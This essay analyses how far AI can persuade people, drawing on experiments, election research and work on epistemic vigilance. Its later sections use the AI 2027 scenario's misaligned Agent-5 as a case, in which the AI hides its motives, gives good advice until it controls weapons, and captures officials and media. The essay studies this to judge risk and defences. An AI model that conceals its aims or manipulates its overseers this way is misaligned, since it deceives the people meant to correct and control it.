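Sceptics argue that some domains, such as chess, leave far more room for skill than others, such as noughts and crosses. Domains with high ceilings tend to have fixed rules, clear results and little noise. Persuasion has none of these, and the people being persuaded resist. On this view, a salesperson needs only modest skill, after which success depends mostly on finding the right customers and trying often. Sceptics likewise see what people call political genius as largely good timing.

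The small spread among human persuaders supports this view, at least for typed chats. But noise alone doesn't create a ceiling. Poker is very noisy, yet strong players win reliably over thousands of hands. Noise hides skill in any single result and slows learning, which makes it harder to train an AI and also means human talent could be larger than it looks. Pushback from opponents is a better argument for a low ceiling, because audiences may respond to a more skilled persuader by becoming more careful.

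Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will probably not meaningfully outperform humans at geopolitical forecasting or mass persuasion, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their essay. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, treats both predictions as already falsified or about to be. That verdict is premature for persuasion. AI has beaten experts in one-to-one conversations with paid study participants, but the prediction concerns influence over whole populations, where reach and attention matter more.

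Another objection appeals to evolution. Our ancestors' survival and reproduction depended on winning allies, mates and arguments, and hardly at all on mathematics. If natural selection has already tuned the human mind for persuasion, it should be harder for an AI to beat us at persuasion than at mathematics or programming.

This is a reasonable guess about how long it will take, but a weak argument for a ceiling. Evolution had to work with one slow voice, a limited memory and a body that can be in only one place, and the AI's measured advantage comes from escaping those limits. Evolution also shaped listeners, who gained by resisting persuasion that harmed them, so the balance between the two sides doesn't show how a new kind of persuader would fare. The objection is stronger for face-to-face meetings, because people began typing to strangers only recently, and losing to a machine at that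 doesn't show that we would lose in person.

### Better persuaders and unpersuadable listeners

Persuasive effects may level off even if persuaders can keep improving. Agreement scores cannot exceed 100, and extra computing power brought diminishing returns in the *Science* experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues add that influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, which would cap the gains for models of any size.

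Turn-by-turn measurements of real people offer a hint of such a limit. Moore, Goodman and colleagues sorted 84 people by how their beliefs changed and found that 44 barely changed their beliefs. The other 40 shifted a lot early on, then moved partway back. Their method will divide any set of people into groups, so these two groups may be less distinct than they sound.

If about half of people really are immovable, an AI could become much more persuasive on average without being able to persuade everyone. Suppose half of all listeners never move and the rest move 26 points, for an average of 13. An AI twice as good at persuading the second half would raise the average to 26 and still have no effect on the first. That would help a mass campaign a great deal, but it wouldn't help persuade an official in the first half. However, each person had only one conversation, on one subject, with one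 model. Someone who won't change their mind about school uniforms may do so on a question they care less about, or with a persuader they have known for a year.

### How much skill the scenario needs

The *AI 2027* scenario does not require most of this. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay by someone who has run many of the AI 2027 team's tabletop exercises, argues that a dangerous AI needs only to convince people of "slightly crazy" things, not that 1 + 1 = 3. The essay's example is a politician whose AI tells him that a trusted adviser is secretly working against him. The writer thinks most players in the exercises underestimate how persuasive such an AI would be.

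A small persuasive advantage could be enough to change the decision of a closely divided committee. Suppose a motion needs six votes out of ten, and each member independently has a 50% chance of supporting it. The motion passes 38% of the time. If an AI raises each member's chance to 60%, without completely converting anyone, the motion passes 63% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real members influence one another and ten points on an opinion scale are not ten points of probability.

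A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubts that slightly better persuasion would be enough for an AI to sway governments, because politicians have learned to discount technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field. The commenter, who admits to low confidence, expects an AI to have similarly limited influence unless it is superintelligent at either persuasion or decision-making. Decision-making is the more plausible route for Agent-5, whose advice keeps turning out to be right. If Agent-5 wins that way, the ceiling on persuasion matters less than how far people defer to a good adviser.

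Researchers could distinguish a plateau from continued growth without waiting for a superintelligence. The simplest way would be to repeat the contests with experts for each new generation of models, keeping the same issues, instructions and kind of participants. They would test each model both normally and limited to human speed and length. If the straight-line trend in the *Science* experiments continues, a model with ten times the computing power should be about 1.6 pp more persuasive, a difference that takes roughly 2,500 conversations per model to detect. Three such generations should add nearly 5 pp.

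If both the normal and slowed-down versions stayed flat through several generations, that would be strong evidence of a plateau for this kind of conversation. If only the normal version improved, the models would be getting better at using the volume of text they can produce, much of which they would lose in a spoken meeting. It would be more worrying if the slowed-down version began to beat the coached debaters by a growing margin, because it would have to be choosing better things to say, and it would keep that skill in a meeting.

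## Moving mass public opinion

AI moved people's opinions by about 13 percentage points in conversations that researchers paid them to have. Public opinion is harder to move, because most people never talk to the AI, and those who do soon hear from its opponents and may drift back to their old views. Political scientists studied these obstacles in election campaigns long before chatbots existed.

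### What election campaigns achieve

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argued that campaigns change very few votes in general elections. Some political scientists have argued since the 1940s that this is true of all campaigns, a view called minimal effects, but by 2017 most reviews of the research had rejected it. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments, most of them randomised, in which American campaigns had sent mail, phoned people, knocked on doors or bought advertising. They then ran nine more studies with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door.

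The table shows how far contact with a campaign shifted votes in the 40 earlier experiments.

| Setting | Average effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
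| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row means that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800, and at best about one in 175. Wherever the data allowed, Kalla and Broockman counted only voters whom a campaign had reached, so unanswered doors don't explain the small effect. A lack of real conversation doesn't explain it either. Working America's canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most and then explained the candidates' records on it. Close to a general election this changed almost no votes, though the same organisation did persuade people in a primary and a special election in 2015.

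Kalla and Broockman reason that a campaign can persuade someone only by telling them something new or by making them think harder about something they already know. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have already learned from the news nearly everything they care to remember, and both sides have made their best points. For most voters, the party label then outweighs everything else. Primaries and ballot measures have no party label to guide voters, so campaigns have more chance to persuade them. Early contact in a general election can also work, because the other side hasn't made its case yet, but the effect fades before anyone votes.

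The experiments count against the argument, made by some critics of minimal effects, that rival campaigns are each persuasive but cancel each other out. Most of the experiments assigned individual voters to be contacted or left alone, and an opponent who didn't know the assignments could not have replied only to the contacted voters. Those voters still chose much the same candidates as the voters left alone.

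Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on television and online advertising. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. They cite Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who ran 59 randomised experiments on political advertisements and found small effects whatever the context, message, sender or audience.

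Simon applies similar reasoning to AI. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks that getting someone's attention is harder and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether the goal is to win an election or to help people quit smoking.

### Chatbots in three national elections

The best evidence that AI can do better than ordinary campaigning comes from a set of experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and each then chatted with an AI randomly assigned to support one of the two. The AI was polite, relied on facts and acknowledged the person's own views. Participants knew that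 it would try to persuade them, and the conversations were short, with three rounds of messages.

Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). That is about four times the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, which David Rand, one of the researchers, called "shockingly large". Vargiu and Nai report that an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit effect.

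The American results fit Kalla and Broockman's account well. Chatbots changed opinions of two famous candidates with party labels only a little, and opinions on an unfamiliar ballot measure much more. The Canadian and Polish results are harder to explain, since those countries also held national elections between well-known parties. American voters may have had less left to learn, because Trump was running for the third time.

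Rival chatbots would also partly cancel each other's effects. If voters were evenly split between Harris and Trump, a Harris chatbot that talked to every Trump supporter would move the average voter about 2 points towards Harris. A Trump chatbot that talked to every Harris supporter would move the average back about 0.8 points.

Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. That is about 1.3 of the original 3.9 points, ten times Kalla and Broockman's figure for real campaigns, but the two numbers measure different things. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a 100-point scale will almost certainly still vote for the same candidate. The participants had also agreed to the chat. In a real campaign, a voter who knows that a chatbot is meant to change their mind can close the window.

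### What is left after five to ten months

Hackenburg and colleagues followed participants for much longer. In September 2026, 2,782 people from their first three experiments rated the same policy proposals again, typically about ten months after their conversations. The follow-up's figures for the effects right after the conversation differ slightly from those in the main experiments because they cover only the people who came back.

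| | Right after the chat (pp) | 5 to 10 months later (pp), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

Similar shares of the AI and human groups returned for the follow-up, and the AI's lead held after the researchers adjusted for those who didn't. The lasting effect also addresses a common doubt about these experiments, that participants only tell researchers what they want to hear. People doing that would have had little reason to give the same answer most of a year later.

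The shift in opinion seems to fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. If people had kept losing 60% of the remaining shift every month, as they did in the first month of the *Science* experiments, only 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, would be left after ten months, instead of about 14%. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different models and issues, and the interval runs from 3% to 26%. But it suggests that a conversation has a lasting effect on only a few people's opinions.

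The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, when participants received a new £1 bonus and chose again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the people who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to the canvassers gave detectably more than the control group.

Fading persuasion is less of a problem for a charity than it seems, because the charity keeps the money people have already given. A persuader who wants one action on one day needs the effect to last only until then. If Kalla and Broockman are right, this is difficult in general elections, because the effect of early contact wears off and late contact doesn't work. The American experiment by Lin and colleagues took place two months before the vote, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot could change votes in the final week.

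### Chatbots that text voters

In 2026 American campaigns began to use chatbots in earnest. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI to text voters although he called himself "personally pretty against AI", CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported just before the midterm elections. The campaign gives the chatbot approved material, and the chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day. It records what voters care about, and in some campaigns it also tries to change their minds. A Republican strategist explained in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

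Few voters reply. Tadepalli, citing the CBS report, says that one campaign got an answer from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10–20% of those who answered stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. The group behind a chatbot supporting Chris Taylor, a candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the chatbot had texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and received replies from just over 10,000, or 0.9%.

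Marty Santalucia, a partner in a firm that sells such chatbots, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both could be right, since a campaign may text the same person several times and a long conversation uses many texts. But Santalucia has a product to sell, and the other two campaigns had response rates below 2%.

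Multiplying the reply rate by the effect on each person who replies gives the average effect across a campaign's whole list. If the chatbot moves each of them as far as AI moved people in the laboratory, a 1.7% reply rate gives

0.017 × 12.9 = 0.22 pp.

Using the effect that remained after five to ten months gives 0.017 × 1.9, or 0.03 pp. On a list of a million voters, 0.22 pp is equivalent to moving 2,200 people from total opposition to total support, and 0.03 pp is equivalent to moving about 320.

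Even 0.22 pp is probably too high for an election. Few people who answer a text will stay for the 14 minutes that a typical laboratory conversation lasted. If only the 10–20% who stayed for an hour were open to persuasion, the average effect would fall to about 0.03 pp before any fading. People's views of candidates are also harder to change than their views of policy proposals. Using the 3.9 points from the American election experiment instead of 12.9 lowers the 0.22 pp estimate to 0.07 pp.

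To move the whole list by one point, a campaign would need about 8% of voters to have a full conversation, or 53% for the effect to last most of a year. Hackenburg and colleagues argue more generally that exposure can matter more than skill in mass persuasion, because online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer.

### The price of a persuaded voter

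Even an effect this small can be worth buying if it is cheap enough. Simon reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A million dollars would then persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000, which could decide a close race. Replacing paid canvassers with a chatbot would therefore cut the cost per persuaded voter by only about a quarter to a half. Generating the conversations costs almost nothing, so most of the money presumably goes on getting people to read them.

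The comparison may also make both methods look cheaper than they are. If a campaign persuades only one voter in 800, as Kalla and Broockman estimate for general elections, it can spend only about 12 cents on each person it contacts to reach the $100 price. That can be enough for a text message but not for a doorstep conversation. Any fading of the effect before election day would also raise the price of a vote.

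### Did the midterms show that AI persuasion fails?

Tadepalli doesn't think AI messages were changing voters' minds. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and the Republicans, who did about 90% of that spending, lost badly. The campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements weren't very effective. Tadepalli adds that if AI messages were changing minds, there should have been a late swing towards the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

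Most of this evidence concerns advertisements that campaigns made with AI. An advertisement is a one-way message whoever makes it, and earlier research on advertising suggests that it will change few votes. AI's main advantage in conversation is that it can write a lot quickly, which does not help in a 30-second video. We can therefore learn very little about chatbots from the failure of these advertisements.

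Even if the chatbots had worked, an effect of 0.22 percentage points among the voters on one campaign's list would have been far too small to notice in the results beside a polling error of four points. The effect also would not necessarily have favoured the Republicans, since Parsi is a Democrat and the group behind the Wisconsin chatbot had previously raised money for judges aligned with the Democrats.

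The polls are also a poor measure of persuasion because pollsters can misjudge who will turn out or fail to reach one side's supporters, and either mistake could easily hide an effect of a point or two. If the advertisements had persuaded people in September, the October polls would already have included that effect, and there would have been no late swing to find.

The result also doesn't show how the Republicans would have done without AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and parties often spend most where they are in trouble. If the advertisements had worked as well as traditional campaigning, which costs $100 a voter on Chen's figures, the Republicans' net advantage of about $150 million would have won them 1.5 million voters, or 1.5% of an electorate of 100 million. They could still have lost badly with those extra voters.

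The reply rate is the best part of Tadepalli's case. It comes from the kind of conversation the experiments studied, and it directly supports the narrower claim in his essay's subtitle, that AIs "can't make you listen". A campaign could learn more by texting a randomly chosen half of its list and then comparing how the two halves voted. Researchers have tested mail and canvassing this way for years.

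### Covert influence operations

Tadepalli finds little sign that governments running secret propaganda campaigns get more out of AI than American candidates do, even though they don't have to obey electoral law or tell the truth. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that use ChatGPT, published in 2024, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, though he offers no measurement.

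This is reasonable evidence that cheaply produced text from unknown accounts doesn't attract an audience, but weaker evidence about AI persuasion in general. The first report describes operations that used the models of 2024, mostly to write posts rather than hold conversations. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports of covert operations that hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. Those would match the experiments better, but an operation that struggles to get replies to its posts will probably struggle to start conversations too.

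### Assistants that people already use

All of these campaigns had to interrupt people, but an AI assistant doesn't, because more than a billion people already use AI by choice. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and cite evidence that such conversations can shift political views. A company trying to influence its users, or an AI trying to do so without the company's knowledge, would not need to send texts to reach them.

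The same multiplication gives very different results here. The figures below assume, for illustration, that half of the public uses the assistant.

| Who discusses the issue with the AI | Share of the target group | Average effect at once (pp) | Average effect after 5 to 10 months (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who answer a campaign's text | 1.7% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One in ten of the assistant's users | 5% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
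| All of the assistant's users | 50% | 6.5 | 0.95 |

In the last row, reach no longer limits the effect, and an immediate shift of 6.5 points in national opinion would be enormous. Even the small effect that remains after several months would exceed what Kalla and Broockman found for real campaigns. The middle row is more realistic for today's assistants, because users choose the topic and most want help with things like an email or a recipe. An assistant that kept bringing up tax policy would annoy people, and journalists would report on it.

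Repetition could matter as much as reach. Suppose someone discusses the same issue with an assistant once a month, each conversation moves them 12.9 points, and 40% of the total shift survives until the next one. After several months, the shift right after each conversation settles at

12.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points,

and it never drops below about 8.6. This is an upper estimate, since the fifth conversation can't supply as many new facts as the first, and somebody who has already moved 10 points may have less room to move further. Hackenburg and colleagues name the effect of repeated conversations as one of the main questions for future research.

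Opponents would find it harder to counter an assistant than a campaign. When both parties can rent equally good chatbots, their efforts partly cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the chatbots would have power over the outcome, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. If one company's assistant favoured a side, its users would hear the opposing case only from other sources. Many would hear it from friends, newspapers and competing assistants, and past campaigns suggest that this is often enough to return people to their original views.

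### What steps 5 and 7 would require

To win a bare majority at step 5 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to raise its approval by about 25 points within a year. A text-message campaign with the reply rates of 2026 would contribute less than a hundredth of that. One full conversation with every American, at the laboratory effect, would bring the average opinion about half as far as it needs to go, and most of the gain would fade within months. (Points on an opinion scale aren't the same as the share of people who approve, so this is only a guide to the size of the task.)

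Agent-5 can do much better because everyone has access to it and people talk to it repeatedly. Opinions about an AI company also depend less on party loyalty than a vote for president does, so they may be easier to change, as opinions on ballot measures are. Monthly conversations could produce a shift of the right size with effects no larger than those researchers have already measured, if most of the public took part and few heard a strong case on the other side. Prosperity would also help. The conversations would have to continue, though, because the opinions they changed would probably slide back if people stopped using Agent-5 or started listening to a rival.

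Research on minimal effects is little help in judging step 7, the complete capture of government and media, because it studied voters who could hear both sides, and a captured press would present only one. Tadepalli also sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations. An AI with that kind of control could keep public opinion where it wanted with modest powers of persuasion, because its messages would be constant and unopposed.

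Getting that control is difficult because no argument put to the general public, however good, would give an AI ownership of newspapers or a say in which rival assistants people may use. The AI would have to persuade the owners, editors and regulators who make those decisions, or buy them out, as the scenario's AIs could probably afford to do by then.

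## Human vigilance against false or self-serving claims

Mass persuasion usually fails, partly because few people pay attention. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that it also fails because people check what others tell them, and that when they make mistakes, they usually trust too little. If he is right, a manipulative AI would have to overcome defences that have stopped most preachers, advertisers and propagandists.

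### Why listeners are hard to fool

Mercier builds on *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), which he wrote with Sperber, Clément and colleagues. The title is their term for the mental checks people use to judge whether a source is competent and well-meaning and whether a claim is plausible. They argue that a listener usually benefits from a message only if it is true, while a speaker benefits if it has the intended effect, true or not. If speakers misled people often enough, listening would do more harm than good, and humans would have evolved to ignore each other. Since we instead get most of our knowledge from other people, they conclude that we must be fairly good at deciding whom and what to believe.

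Some psychologists think that people believe by default and doubt only afterwards. In one experiment, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then saw whether each was true or false. Those who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care about the statements. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. On this view, people check claims more carefully when more depends on the answer.

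### The four checks

If an adviser tells an official that a rival country has built a new kind of missile, the official has, on Mercier's account, four ways to judge the claim.

1. Plausibility. The official compares the claim with what they already believe. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind anyway, so this takes almost no effort. A claim that fits usually gets through.
2. Argument. If the claim doesn't fit, the adviser can offer evidence and explain it. In laboratory studies, most people who have confidently given the wrong answer to a logic puzzle change their minds when someone shows them a good argument for the right one.
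3. Competence. The official considers whether the adviser is in a position to know, and how often the adviser has been right before. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate.
4. Motives. The official asks what the adviser would gain by misleading them. Nobody trusts a friend's advice to fold during a poker game, but the same friend is usually trustworthy elsewhere, because lying would put the friendship at risk.

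These checks can run at the same time, and a claim doesn't have to pass all of them. People may accept a plausible claim from a stranger, but they need a strong argument or a trusted source to accept an implausible one.

To guard against self-serving claims, people need to know what a speaker wants, because they are bad at spotting lies from the speaker's behaviour. Sperber and colleagues cite research in which even trained observers struggled to detect lies and adults struggled to tell when three-year-olds were lying.

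### The sceptic's argument about AI

Applied to AI, the theory gives an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. People accept a claim that clashes with their beliefs only if they find the argument for it convincing or trust its source.
2. Following a good argument takes time, and a source has to earn trust.
3. AI makes persuasive text cheaper and more polished, but it gives people no extra time to read and doesn't make an unknown source trustworthy.
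4. Therefore AI will not change minds much more than skilled humans already do.

Mercier made much the same case in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, though he admitted that he knew little about language models. He expects that few people would read even a book more persuasive than any human could write, and that most of those readers would already have strong views. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the limit of persuasion is not far above what the most charismatic people can achieve.

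The third premise is the weakest. Mercier says that the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could answer each reader's objections in person, but doesn't see how anyone could do that at scale. Chatbots can answer individual objections from many people at once. Mercier also says that advertising fails partly because it has no time to make an argument, whereas a 14-minute conversation with a chatbot leaves plenty of time for one. His theory therefore gives us reason to expect chatbots to be more persuasive than advertisements among people who agree to talk to them. Stafford interprets the recent experiments this way in *Language models are persuasive*. He thinks that models persuade as people do, with evidence and argument, and that what's new is the scale.

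The conclusion is reassuring only if people can tell good arguments from bad ones that look good. The Traditions of Conflict review of *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people are less gullible than often thought, but doubts that their vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether evidence can change conspiracy beliefs, which are reputed to resist it. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and asked each to describe the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated.

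The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A drop of that size would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so many participants still leaned towards their theory. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

This supports Mercier's claim that people respond to good arguments, but it doesn't fit his account of conspiracy theories. He thinks people often hold such beliefs for status or company and seldom act on them, so arguments won't change their minds. But many participants changed their minds, at least in part. Perhaps nobody had answered their particular evidence before, and an AI can do this more patiently than most people.

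The same ability can also spread false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. So a change of mind after a conversation with an AI does not by itself show that the AI gave good reasons.

### Failing to notice false claims

The contests between AI and human experts give more direct evidence on whether people notice falsehoods. After each conversation, participants rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of the partner's claims that fact-checking software had found inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so that share accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in how dishonest the partner seemed.

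Participants were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some AI models made far more false claims than others, so equal accuracy among the persuaders can't explain this result.

The plausibility check failed because it works by catching claims that contradict what a person knows, such as a claim that there is an elephant in the garden. Someone who doesn't know how many homes Britain built last year has no belief that a false figure would contradict, so the check is little use against an invented statistic of a believable size.

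There are reasons not to read too much into the correlation. A false claim isn't necessarily a lie, and participants who noticed one may not have thought their partner dishonest. The stakes were also low, and people check claims less when little depends on them. Most importantly, participants were talking to an anonymous stranger whose record they didn't know and whose motives they could only guess at, so the experiments mostly tested the checks on plausibility and argument. Mercier puts more weight on reputation, and expects people to keep trusting newspapers and colleagues who would suffer if their claims proved false.

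This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is also a large concession. If people can't recognise false claims by their content, they have to judge the source correctly to avoid being misled, and AI is an unfamiliar kind of source.

### Does AI give off the wrong signals?

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests that conversational AI may get past vigilance without deceiving anyone. People treat certain qualities as signs of a trustworthy speaker because they are hard for a human to produce. Talking fluently about a complicated subject usually takes knowledge, and patient attention to someone's problem usually takes goodwill. A chatbot produces both easily, whether or not what it says is right. It also has no visible commission to earn or election to win, so it doesn't arouse the suspicion that a salesperson does.

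Maynard calls an AI's fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't show what they would show in a person. Advertisers' boasts are also easy to make, but everyone knows this and discounts them. Maynard adds that users may ask an AI whether an argument is sound or a source reliable, which leaves the checking to the system they should be checking. Training can make this worse, because models learn to give answers that people like, and people sometimes prefer well-written flattery to a correct answer.

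Maynard acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly, and the best evidence supports only parts of it. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe statements that are easy to process, even when they know better or have been warned. Maynard also cites a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking, but notes that less critical people may use AI more.

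The *Science* experiments, Maynard's most prominent evidence, compared AI systems only with each other, so they don't support his claim that AI messages persuade better than human ones. The later contests did include human persuaders, but they give the hypothesis little support. When the AI was limited to human speed and message length, it could still write fluently and attentively, yet it only matched the coached debaters. Nobody had told participants that they were talking to a machine, so the AI's apparent lack of self-interest couldn't have helped it much.

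A better test would show people identical advice from an AI and from a human expert, vary how fluent and confident it was, and count how many errors they caught in each version. Repeating the test after months of use would show whether people learn. Maynard thinks they might if they find out about the AI's mistakes, as they learned to distrust advertising. He also expects people to stay more vigilant when they know that an AI may be misleading them, face an important decision, have expertise, or compare the AI with other sources.

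### How Agent-5 would fare against the four checks

The officials whom Agent-5 advises in *AI 2027* meet some of those conditions. They are making important decisions, and they know that researchers suspected its predecessor of being misaligned. But they have no equally capable source to compare it with. Agent-5 also does well on three of the four checks with little deception, because its suggestions fit what officials already believe, its arguments are good, and its record as an adviser is excellent, so it mainly has to hide its motive.

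A record of good advice is weaker evidence about an adviser's motives than it seems. Suppose an official thinks Agent-5 is equally likely to be loyal or disloyal, and assumes that a loyal adviser always gives good advice while a disloyal one does so 95% of the time. A disloyal adviser would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of making 100 good recommendations in a row, so after seeing 100, the official should be more than 99% sure that Agent-5 is loyal. But if a disloyal AI would also give good advice every time while it waited for more power, the record isn't evidence either way, and the odds are still even.

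The 95% figure is mistaken, though the mistake is a natural one because human traitors usually can't behave perfectly for years. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber 2013) attributes speakers' honesty largely to listeners' vigilance. Someone who expects to need our trust again next year has a reason not to abuse it today. Agent-5 has the same reason until it controls enough factories and weapons that it no longer needs anyone's trust. Its good behaviour before then is what vigilance is meant to produce, and is little evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

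Asking other people whether to trust Agent-5 wouldn't help much. Sperber and colleagues note that agreement is good evidence only if people reached their views independently, and that many reputations spread because everyone repeats them. If 50 officials vouch for Agent-5 because it has been useful to each of them, they are all making the same inference, that good advice implies good intentions.

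Societies have stronger checks than individual judgement, such as cross-examination, peer review and professional certification. Certification usually requires experts who know more than the candidate, and no human knows more than Agent-5. Cross-examination needs only a capable opponent, and Buterin's proposal would give that role to an independent AI.

### Where the sceptic is still right

Vigilance should remain a strong defence against claims that contradict what people know well or that would plainly hurt them. Mercier points to the Korean War, when captors starved and beat prisoners while making them study communism, and converted almost nobody. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where a scientist told people to give a stranger electric shocks, participants tended to refuse orders given without reasons and went on only after hearing why the research mattered. About a quarter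 of those who believed the shocks were real continued to the highest voltage. An AI that simply told a general to surrender, or told voters that their prosperity was an illusion, would probably not persuade them.

Agent-5 rarely attempts anything like this. For instance, it warns commanders who already fear China about Chinese weapons. It makes its requests in small steps, each of which looks reasonable given the last. The sceptic's argument is strongest at the end of the scenario, when the AIs ask for the land where people live, but by then humans can no longer safely refuse.

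Vigilance can also protect an untrustworthy adviser. In AI 2027, the Americans truthfully warn China's leaders about DeepCent-2. The leaders are right to check the Americans' motives, but they dismiss the warning because it comes from a rival and contradicts DeepCent-2's long record of good service.

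## Persuading a few decision-makers

In *AI 2027*, a ten-member committee, a president and some military commanders make the decisions that give Agent-5 its power. Persuading so few people avoids some of the obstacles that defeat election campaigns, but it also creates new ones.

### How officials differ from voters

An election campaign first has to get people's attention, and fewer than two in a hundred voters answer its texts. But a committee member responsible for an AI system has to read the reports about it. Most of a single conversation's effect on opinion fades within months, but an adviser who sees an official every week can renew the effect before it fades and answer objections from the previous week.

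Party loyalty weakens most persuasion in general elections, but many of the questions officials decide have no party line. The question of whether a round of retraining has made Agent-4 safe is more like an obscure ballot measure, and campaigns did change minds on those. Persuading one person also matters far more on a committee of ten than in an electorate of a hundred million.

A persuader can offer officials more than arguments. Legislators have little time, and according to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, an article on foreign lobbying, they favour people who can offer electoral support or useful policy information in return. Agent-5 has plenty of information to trade, and an official who takes such a deal may vote Agent-5's way without changing their beliefs.

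But officials have defences that voters lack. They often know their subject, or employ people who do. Their rivals look for mistakes, and they may have to defend a decision to a hostile legislature, so an argument has to remain convincing when someone other than the persuader makes it. They also know that lobbyists represent clients, and discount what lobbyists tell them.

Some of these defences can work in a persuader's favour. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) points out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings. An AI that convinces the person who writes the briefing may therefore not need to convince the minister. Accountability can also make officials prefer whichever choice is easier to defend. A member of the Oversight Committee who votes to pause and then sees China take the lead would find that vote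 hard to defend.

### Getting access

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donations buy access. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of the offices about the donations, and those offices were more willing to hear from the members. In their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman stress that these were ordinary donors, none of them famous, and expect big donors to get access much more easily.

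In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom of information requests to municipalities in five American states and found no such advantage for donors. The two results may not conflict, because the law requires a city to answer a records request from anyone, while a congressional office can refuse a meeting. Neither experiment measured whether access changed a policy.

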